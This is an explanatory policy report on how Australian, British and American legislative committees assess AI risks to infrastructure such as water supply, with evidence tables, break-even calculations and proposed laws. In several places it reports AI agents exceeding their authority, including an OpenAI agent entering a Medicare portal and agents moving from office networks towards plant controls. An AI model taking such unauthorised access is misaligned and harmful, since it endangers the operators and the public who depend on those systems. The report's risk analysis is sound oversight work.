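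On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate review by its own agencies. One was to consider a new offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

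#### The final report

The committee published *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way* later in November, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the main safeguards would work.

Independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. A company that trains its models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of government AI safety institutes. Such access might have helped before the Hugging Face intrusion, although OpenAI's staff misjudged the warnings and an outsider could have done the same. The proposal also depends on finding enough qualified people. ACS has asked the government where they will come from and how anyone will know they are capable.

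Companies would have clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The committee also wants to extend Australia's "limited-use" protections, so that regulators could not penalise a company based on information it had been required to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. For example, if a developer reported that its agent had entered a water utility's network, a regulator could not use that report to fine the developer. The regulator could still investigate independently, perhaps using the utility's records, and impose a penalty for what it found. This would remove one reason to hide an incident, but it would not help with incidents that a developer has not noticed, such as the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took almost two months to discover.

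The proposed early access condition would give Australian agencies, presumably including the Australian Signals Directorate, early access to a company's most advanced models only if the company trains them in Australia. A company that trains everything in the United States would not have to provide it, and some companies might avoid training in Australia because of the condition. The directorate would still depend on its connection to American models.

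Other recommendations cover data centres and automated decisions by government, and numbers 31 to 38 cover copyright and training data. Senator Pocock dissented, arguing among other things that AI companies should have to seek permission to use creators' work. The committee recommends licensing large data centres, but most of its safeguards apply to AI companies, not to the water plants and power stations that those companies' mistakes might damage.

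#### What the committee could find out

Australian parliamentary committees can usually summon witnesses and demand documents. Under a 1987 law, either house can jail a person for up to six months for contempt, or fine a company up to A$25,000. These powers are of little use against an executive who stays in California, and the fine would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. The committee depended largely on OpenAI's cooperation for the company's account.

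Parliament obtained some of the government's side on 23 November, when a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. By then the committee was publishing its final report or about to.

The committee calls for a "proportionate, risk-based framework". A regulator needs some way to rank risks before it can make its rules proportionate to them, but neither Xinhua nor Piper Alderman reports any estimate by the committee of how likely AI is to cause serious harm.

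A full government reply may take a long time. The November announcement came before the final report, so it could respond only to the letter. An earlier Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI, and the government tabled its response about 16 months later, on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). The Australian Academy of Science, which wants the levy to pay for public computing, has already complained in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* that the new committee recognised the need for such computing but did not say how to fund it.

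### How remits shaped three British inquiries

The Australian committee's remit was AI in general. British committees have had narrower remits, and their conclusions differ accordingly. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?* on 16 November 2026. An earlier Lords committee studied AI in weapon systems and published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. The House of Commons Defence Committee published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* in January 2025.

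| Committee | Remit | Emphasis | Examples of what it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords, national resilience | National and local resilience | Danger | A cabinet minister for resilience; regular stress tests across sectors |
| Lords, AI in weapon systems | AI in weapons | Control | Human control throughout a weapon's life; no AI in nuclear command |
| Commons, defence | AI skills and capacity in defence | Adoption | More specialists; better data and computing; easier access for small firms |

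#### Danger

The National Resilience Committee treated AI as one of many things that could make an emergency worse. The committee's *Are we ready?* calls the government "complacent" and argues that most plans deal with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and not with several that happen together or set one another off. This is the same problem as the cascades described earlier, and it exists with or without AI. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reports the committee's example of the food supply, in which nine companies supply 94.5% of Britain's retail food through 131 distribution hubs.

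The Lords committee's remedies are therefore mostly for the organisations that would suffer the damage, and aim to make the country better able to cope when something fails. They include legal duties for businesses essential to national resilience, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). The Australian committee concentrated instead on making AI companies safer. A country could do both, and the British approach would also help in emergencies unrelated to AI, such as storms.

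#### Control

The weapons committee was much more concerned with who decides to use force. It wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, arguing that they are difficult to regulate without one. Members asked whether commanders could understand and control an AI-enabled weapon well enough to obey the laws of war. Error rates would help to answer that question, although it has no simple numerical answer.

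In its February 2024 reply, the government agreed that people must remain responsible for the use of force but declined to adopt a definition. On nuclear weapons, it cited its existing commitment to human political control.

#### Adoption

The Defence Committee worried that Britain's armed forces were adopting AI too slowly. It found shortages of skilled staff, usable data and computing infrastructure, and a gap between the ministry's ambitions and its actions. On this view, the main risk is that an adversary will use AI better. Government policy has since moved closer to the committee's position. In June 2025 ministers accepted all the recommendations of the Strategic Defence Review, an independent study that called for much greater use of AI and autonomous systems.

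The same event can support both defence inquiries, even though they can seem contradictory. After the strike on the school at Minab, one could ask who checked the target and how long they had, which is a question about control, and why the main targeting database was so antiquated, which is a question about adoption. A minister would need to read both reports to come across both questions.

Two other inquiries in 2026 show the same effect. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and compensation for people harmed by AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) presents safety as a condition for the public trust that the economy needs if businesses are to adopt AI. The committee started from different concerns than the Australian proposals but reached similar conclusions.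 It found that Britain had no legal powers to inspect models or to stop dangerous development or use, and no compulsory reporting of incidents.

### What British committees could see

Committees of both houses can call for people, papers and records, but in practice they rely on cooperation, because neither house has jailed or fined a reluctant witness for more than a century. Only a vote of the whole house can order a secretary of state to hand over a department's papers. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which Parliament set up by law, routinely sees secret material, but none of the three inquiries had that access.

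The National Resilience Committee held at least 19 evidence sessions. The 16 April transcript in its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) lists a deputy director of the Government Cyber Unit and a managing director from Accenture's cybersecurity business, which sells protection against the attacks under discussion. The 9 July transcript lists a former security minister and a former deputy national security adviser. Former officials can often speak more freely than serving ones, but what they know may be out of date.

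Its published summary quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, as saying that AI was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyberattacks to biological weapons. It also reports more than 90,000 attempted cyberattacks a year on Britain's defence systems, or about one every six minutes. That figure means little without the number of attempts that succeeded and the harm they did.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a UK minister, said in an answer to Parliament that officials assess the likelihood and impact of the most serious risks to digital infrastructure in the National Security Risk Assessment (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2025). The full assessment is secret. The public version, the National Risk Register, places each risk in one of five likelihood bands, from less than 0.2% to more than 25%. The estimates cover two years for deliberate attacks and five years for other hazards.

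The bands are more informative than most of the American assessments, but they are too wide to settle some decisions. If a safeguard is worth buying when the chance of an attack over two years is above 0.4%, a minister cannot tell from a rating of 0.2% to 1% whether to buy it. The register has also treated AI mainly as a long-term trend that worsens other risks, and has not given it a band of its own. A rise in the rating for cyberattacks could therefore reflect AI, a war or better reporting, and readers could not tell which.

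Secrecy limited the two defence inquiries differently. The Ministry of Defence does not publish error rates for the AI it uses, so the weapons committee could not show the public how often people needed to correct the software, and the Defence Committee could not show how much better the armed forces would perform with more of it.

The government has so far given only a brief response to the resilience report. London Business News' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'* reports that the Cabinet Office is reviewing the recommendations and has defended its record by pointing to a large home defence exercise planned for 2027 and more than £1 billion of spending on pandemic security. The exercise could test the committee's main criticism if its planners simulate several services failing at once.

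## How a committee can assess the risks before legislating

A committee can often decide whether a safeguard is worth paying for, or a law worth passing, without forecasting how AI will develop. It does need to establish what it wants to protect, how that could fail, how good the evidence is, and what each measure would have to achieve. The procedure below covers these questions in order, using a town's water supply as the main example.

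### Define the service and list how it could fail

"AI and water" is too broad a subject for a committee to assess. The committee can instead assess the risks to a specific service, such as "safe water at the tap, with no interruption longer than 12 hours". It can then include failures such as a loss of water pressure and leave out billing errors. The time limit also helps it judge safeguards, since a tank that lasts eight hours is not enough by itself. For early warning, the service might be a missile alert that a second kind of sensor has confirmed before it reaches a leader.

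If the committee later turns its definition into law, it will have to decide whether to use a general principle, a list or both. In 2024 an Australian Senate committee recommended both for high-risk uses of AI, with a non-exhaustive list, according to the Parliament of Australia. Operators can check whether the list includes their use, and the principle can cover uses that nobody has thought of yet.

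The next step is to list failure modes. NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* summarises a method that Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy developed at RAND in 2024, in which each scenario consists of a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence. For example, an intruder with AI help (the threat) uses a default password (the vulnerability) to stop the water pumps, and a hospital loses water (the consequence). Listing only "AI cyberattack" would omit the vulnerability and the consequence, which here suggest two possible remedies, changing the password and giving the hospital a water tank. The committee should ask both the people who wrote the list and its critics what is missing.

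### Grade the evidence

For each failure mode, the committee grades the evidence for mechanism, frequency and consequence separately. It can grade a mechanism as observed, tested or argued, as in the earlier tables of possible disasters. For frequency, the committee records whether anyone has counted cases and, if so, out of how many. A consequence is bounded if an engineer can defend an upper limit on the harm. A one-page table for the town might look like this:

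| Failure mode | Mechanism | Frequency | Consequence | Existing or possible safeguard | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dosing model drifts after the plant changes its water source | Observed | No count | Bounded if the pump cannot deliver a dangerous dose | Independent chlorine sensor | A year of logged errors |
| An intruder uses AI to reach the controllers | Tested, with a near miss at Monterrey | No count | Partly bounded by past attacks without known AI help | Strong passwords; controllers off the public internet | Reports that include failed attempts |
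| An outside AI agent enters the office network and goes on to the controls | First step observed; second argued | No count | Not bounded | Separation of office and plant | Developers' counts of tasks and oversteps |
| An operator accepts false advice from an AI assistant | Tested | Experiments only | Depends on the equipment's limits | A second source of information | Drills that include false advice |
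| A supplier sends a faulty update to every customer | Observed in ordinary software | No count for AI | Not bounded until someone counts the customers | Updates in stages; manual operation | A register of shared suppliers |
| A supplier withdraws the model | Observed in June 2026 | One case | Bounded if the plant can run without it | Manual operation | A drill with the model switched off |

Averaging the grades into one score would be a mistake, because each kind of gap in the evidence needs different work. If the mechanism is in doubt, the committee can ask for a laboratory test. If nobody has counted cases, it can consider compulsory reporting. If nobody can estimate how severe the harm could be, it needs an engineer to inspect the plant.

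### Check which safeguards and powers already exist

A safeguard on paper may not work in practice, so the committee should ask when someone last tested it. It should also ask who has the legal power to require it. In March 2023, for example, the EPA told states to check water utilities' cybersecurity during regular inspections, and presented this as an interpretation of existing rules. Three states and two industry associations sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and skipped the process for making a new rule. An appeals court suspended the requirement that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Sabin counts it among several efforts to strengthen security that have run into legal, political and funding obstacles.

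The dispute was largely about who could impose minimum security requirements and how, so it does not show that the requirements are a bad idea. A committee that had first checked the agency's powers could have proposed giving it clear authority to impose them. Federal law already requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and automated equipment. But they only have to certify to the EPA that they have done the assessments, so a committee could not find the assessments themselves in the agency's files.

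Australia is conducting a government-wide check for systems vulnerable to AI agents, due by March 2027, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Legislators writing a law before then could include a way to take the results into account.

### Questions for witnesses

The gaps in the evidence table suggest what to ask. Operators know most about consequences and safeguards:

- Which AI outputs can change a setting without a person's approval, and what physically prevents a dangerous setting?
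- When did staff last run the plant by hand, and for how long?
- What happens on the first day if the supplier withdraws the model?
- Which executive is responsible for AI failures? A participant in the workshop that Crichton and colleagues reported on called this risk a "hot potato" that senior managers pass around.

Developers hold most of the records on their agents' behaviour:

- How many tasks did agents carry out under normal customer conditions, and in how many did they exceed their authority?
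- How long did the company take to notice each incident, and then to tell the victim?
- What result would stop a release, and who could overrule that decision?
- How many infrastructure operators depend on each model?

Intelligence agencies can see attacks that outsiders cannot:

- In which known attacks did AI make a difference, and how can analysts tell?
- What range of probabilities would the agency's most sceptical and most worried analysts accept?
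- Which parts of the answer can the committee publish?

Independent testers can explain how far a result applies outside the laboratory:

- Who paid for the test, chose the objectives and had the right to block publication?
- How many attempts failed, and were the model's safeguards switched on?
- Was anyone defending the system?
- What access did the developer or operator refuse?

### Closed hearings, interests and technical staff

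Operators and intelligence agencies will answer some of these questions only in private. Closed hearings are reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but they protect weak claims from outside criticism. A committee can limit this problem by publishing its evidence grades, the number of witnesses it heard in private and whether the secret evidence changed its conclusions. It can also ask an agency whether the risk is above or below a set threshold, which reveals far less than the estimate itself.

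Information Age reported that the Australian government withheld its full review of the Medicare breach, so readers can judge whether the recommendations sound sensible, but not how well the findings support them. Legislators with security clearances could at least check that support on readers' behalf.

A committee should ask every witness about funding, products for sale, shares and confidentiality agreements, even when the witness's work is good. For example, Microsoft helped to pay for the workshop report by Crichton and colleagues, which states this on its opening pages. Confidentiality agreements can also keep evidence from reaching the committee. Former employees of AI companies told British MPs about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and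 Security*. Legislators could offer such witnesses a protected way to give evidence.

Governments also have interests. The Queenslander reported that before the Australian committee sent its October letter, a senior adviser in the prime minister's office suggested changes to a draft and wrote "fine" beside some passages. Its chair and her deputy insisted that the committee was working independently. A committee could prevent such disputes by publishing any comments that ministers or companies make on its drafts.

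To ask good questions, a committee also needs people who can recognise an evasive answer. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote that it was "disappointing" that the Australian committee had not put harder questions to OpenAI's Jason Kwon. When Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied harder questions himself (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Academics can help, but a committee should not have to rely on volunteers. For this subject it needs at least an engineer who has worked in a plant, someone who has tested AI models and a statistician, all with clearances for the closed sessions. Congressman Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews,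 CISA Resources*).

### Two break-even calculations

With the evidence graded, the committee can compare measures. Two invented examples show how.

In the first, securing 1,000 water utilities costs $20 million a year, or $20,000 each. The work prevents 80% of disruptions, and each disruption costs $2 million. If *p* is the yearly chance of a disruption at one unsecured utility, the saving per utility is 0.8 × $2 million × *p*, or $1.6 million × *p*. This equals the cost when

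*p* = 20,000 ÷ 1,600,000 = 1.25%

At that rate, 1,000 unsecured utilities would have 12.5 disruptions a year. The programme would prevent ten of them and save exactly the $20 million it cost.

In the second example, keeping the ability to run essential equipment by hand costs $10 million a year and would halve the $5 billion loss from a national failure. It would save $2.5 billion if the failure happened, so the break-even probability is 10 ÷ 2,500, or 0.4% a year.

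Suppose the most sceptical credible witness puts the yearly chance of the national failure at 0.5% and the most worried puts it at 5%. Their estimates differ tenfold, but both are above 0.4%, so the committee can approve the manual fallback without deciding who is right. If the same range applied to a disruption at a single utility, it would extend both below and above 1.25%, and the committee would need better evidence before paying for the security programme.

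It may be easier to find out which utilities are exposed than to predict what attackers will do. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 utilities have controllers on the public internet and a 5% yearly chance of disruption, while the other 800 have a 0.3% chance. The average is 1.24%, so securing all of them would cost slightly more than it saved. Securing only the 200 exposed utilities would cost $4 million and save $16 million.

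A committee can do the same calculation with real figures. In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 exposed US water systems. If 100 were attacked every year, and each was a separate utility that suffered a $2 million disruption, each exposed utility's annual chance of disruption would be above 1.25% as long as fewer than 8,000 utilities were exposed. These are large assumptions, but they let the committee ask how many utilities are exposed instead of debating Iran's intentions.

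### Where the calculation fails

The result is only as reliable as the figures for cost, effectiveness and loss. If the security programme prevented 40% of disruptions instead of 80%, its break-even probability would double to 2.5%. If each disruption also cost $500,000 instead of $2 million, it would rise to 10%. A committee should therefore ask for the lowest and highest plausible value of each figure, and repeat the calculation with both.

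When the threshold is very low, a committee may not be able to tell from experience whether the risk is above or below it. It would need roughly 750 comparable years without a national failure to conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the yearly chance of one was below 0.4%.

Averages also hide common-cause failures. A shared fault that stops all 1,000 utilities once every 80 years produces the same average as 12.5 scattered disruptions a year. But the loss per utility would be far more than $2 million, because no neighbouring utility could help.

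Measures can affect one another as well. If better security would also prevent 80% of national failures, the fallback would help only with the remaining 20%, so it would be justified only if the original chance of a failure exceeded 2%, rather than 0.4%. Attackers who find one group of utilities well protected may also move on to another, in which case the country gains less than calculated.

Finally, someone has to decide how much weight to give a death or a day without water when estimating losses, and whether it is fair for one town's customers to pay for a benefit to another's. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept, with the AI Security Institute supplying technical evidence and a separate regulator enforcing their decisions. This division is sensible because engineers have no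 special authority to decide how much a death should count.

### Deciding when nobody can agree on probabilities

If experts cannot agree on a range, a committee can compare how measures perform in several possible futures. In another invented example, its options for the next ten years are to wait, to pay $100 million for manual fallback that halves the loss from any major failure, or to ban AI from controlling plants, which costs $1.5 billion in lost savings. Either AI or a storm might cause a major failure, which would cost $5 billion. The ban prevents only a failure caused by AI.

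| Total cost over ten years ($ million) | No major failure | Failure caused by AI | Failure caused by a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Manual fallback | 100 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Ban | 1,500 | 1,500 | 6,500 |

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making to find an option that does acceptably well in many futures rather than best in the most likely one. If the most the country can bear is $3 billion, only the fallback stays within the limit in all three futures. Analysts then look for conditions that would make that option fail. The fallback would exceed the limit if it prevented less than 42% of the loss, so the committee should ask for drills to find out how much it prevents. Real studies use a computer to run hundreds or thousands of futures. The main objection is that the answer depends on the futures and limits the analysts choose. For example, no option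 in the table would pass with a limit of $2.5 billion.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one for the future that occurs. The extra cost is the option's regret, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. If AI causes a failure, the ban is the best option, costing $1.5 billion, and the fallback costs $1.1 billion more. That is the fallback's largest regret in any of the three futures, compared with $3.5 billion for waiting and $3.9 billion for the ban, so the rule selects the fallback. But the rule doesn't use probabilities. It would select the fallback even if the chance of a major failure were one in a million, although the fallback pays for itself only when the chance over ten years is above 4%.

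The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weaker version would support the fallback. A stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe, which would support the ban. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle is paralysing, because every option carries risks. In the table, the most expensive outcome occurs under the ban, if a storm causes the failure.

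These methods are most useful when they agree, as robust decision making, minimax regret and the weaker precautionary principle do here. If they disagree, the committee still learns which assumption it has to defend.

### Match laws to failure modes

A legal measure should address a particular line in the evidence table. Five kinds cover most of the failure modes for a water supply:

| Measure | What it can reduce | What it leaves out | Example and status in early December 2026 |
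|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum security | Intrusions through default passwords or exposed controllers | Drift and faulty updates | EPA requirement, withdrawn in 2023 |
| Incident reporting | Repeated failures and gaps in the evidence | Incidents that nobody notices | US and Australian proposals |
| Limits on AI authority | Harm from wrong commands, false readings and automation bias | Outside attackers | EU AI Act; main duties from December 2027 |
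| Independent audits | Misjudged safeguards | Problems that arise between audits | US and Australian proposals |
| Access for testers | Unknown dangerous abilities in new models | How often attackers will use them | US bill on compulsory reviews |

Minimum security requirements have the best evidence behind them, but the utilities that need them most may be least able to pay for them. Crichton and colleagues found that operators' resources had a major effect on how well they could manage AI risks, and recommended sharing staff and expertise. If a law sets requirements without providing money or help, operators may get certified without making their plants safer.

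Legislators writing an incident-reporting law have to decide what counts as an incident, who must report it and when the deadline starts to run. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. Reporting rules should also cover near misses, which are more common than disasters and so provide earlier evidence of how often failures occur.

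The EU's AI Act also offers the clearest example of limits on AI authority. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must design these systems so that people can override or stop them and are aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. However, the Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that infrastructure does not need in order to function, so a model that forecasts demand for a grid operator may fall outside the high-risk category. Providers assess their own compliance for this category, and the Act excludes systems exclusively for military or national security purposes.

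The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

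Audits and testing address another weakness, that developers judge their own products. According to the Society for Computers & Law, British MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them, while independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. Their committee wanted a new assessment whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or use changed materially. This would help catch faults that an annual audit might find months late.

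Some legislators also want the power to shut models down. A shutdown could contain a dangerous agent, but an infrastructure operator may depend on the same model, as the interruption of June 2026 showed on a small scale. A shutdown law would be safer if it required infrastructure operators to have a working fallback first.

### Proposals in the United States and Australia

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes many US bills, most of them aimed at AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents, commission independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their systems. The AI Agent Accountability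 Act and the CLAIM Act would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue those responsible. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for organisations that use agents.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review the most powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. This would stop officials from blocking a model through inaction, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous one through. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only a voluntary review and ruled out compulsory licensing.

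As the two accounts describe them, none of these bills would require a water utility to change a default password. A Senate spending proposal comes closer to addressing the problem by recommending more than $60 million to hire staff for critical posts at CISA and a cybersecurity adviser for every state.

The bills' prospects are unclear. In September, a bipartisan group of three senators was negotiating an AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, but a Republican president can veto what they pass. Congresswoman Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without its Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one. Any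 bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Australia had firmer plans, but *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that officials were still writing the bills. Developers of the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government's November announcement gave no start date or threshold for deciding which companies the requirements would cover. It also left out protection for information in incident reports, which the parliamentary committee later recommended. In July the government had expected to introduce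 its AI standards in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

Another Australian bill was much closer to becoming law. On 24 November, WFTV's *Australia set to pass a digital duty of care law* reported a political deal on fines of up to 5% of global revenue for online services, including AI chatbots, that fail to protect people from seriously harmful material. The bill deals with what people see and do online, so a town that wants its dosing model checked would need a different law.

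### The costs of acting too early and too late

Acting early can waste money or discourage useful technology. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, though with considerable uncertainty. It warned that badly designed rules could hold back adoption, and wanted rules specific to AI only as a last resort. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in July that trying to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk" could cost the country investment, according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. Because of the EU's delay, companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money sooner than they had to, and those that waited gained an advantage.

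Australia also shows the risk of waiting to legislate. In December 2025, about a year after a Senate committee recommended a dedicated AI law, the government put ten mandatory guardrails on hold (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). Six months later, OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Nobody has shown that the guardrails would have stopped it, but a legal reporting deadline could have shortened the four weeks or more between OpenAI's security team recording the breach and the company telling the government.

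The manual fallback example allows a rough comparison between delaying and acting too early. If the true chance of a national failure is 1% a year, each year of delay has an expected cost of $15 million ($25 million in extra losses minus the $10 million saved). If it is 0.1%, each year of acting too early wastes $7.5 million. A committee that considers these two probabilities equally likely should act now, because delaying by mistake costs twice as much as acting too early.

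That comparison favours early action because the fallback is inexpensive and easy to stop, unlike a ban that drives away suppliers and skilled staff. Legislators can therefore start with reporting, basic security and practice in running equipment by hand, and leave the most restrictive measures until better figures are available. They need not wait for those figures if the harm is irreversible. For example, nobody can reverse a nuclear launch, so legislators can ban AI from authorising one without first estimating how often it would fail.

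### Set dates and events for review

Any law will rest on assumptions that may not last. The RAND method described earlier, for example, came with a forecast that AI would very likely still be "narrow" (limited to particular kinds of task) ten years later. A law based on such a forecast needs a set date for checking whether the forecast still holds. A fixed review after two years would suit most of the measures here, with the government required to reply within six months.

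Some events should bring the review forward. For a water supply, these could include the first confirmed physical damage from an AI-assisted attack, a public test in which models defeat active defenders, or the sudden withdrawal of a model that many utilities use. The committee should list these events before a frightening news story or an industry campaign can influence the choice.

Reviews can also justify loosening rules. If the 1,000 secured utilities report no disruptions for two years, the committee has 2,000 utility-years of data. Assuming disruptions are independent, the upper bound on the yearly rate is about 0.15%. The programme prevents 80% of disruptions, so without it the rate would be at most about 0.75%. This is below the break-even probability of 1.25%, so the committee would have good reason to narrow the programme to the most exposed utilities.

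The review also needs a body to carry it out, and a temporary committee dissolves once it has reported. Australia's AI committee recommended a standing parliamentary committee, according to Piper Alderman. Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* from another inquiry proposes a joint committee, established by law, to oversee AI and other emerging technologies continuously. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties in the US House of Representatives have formed a caucus that plans to examine the causes of AI failures soon after they happen and inform Congress's response. A caucus can react quickly but has no power to summon witnesses, so a committee would still have to obtain the records.
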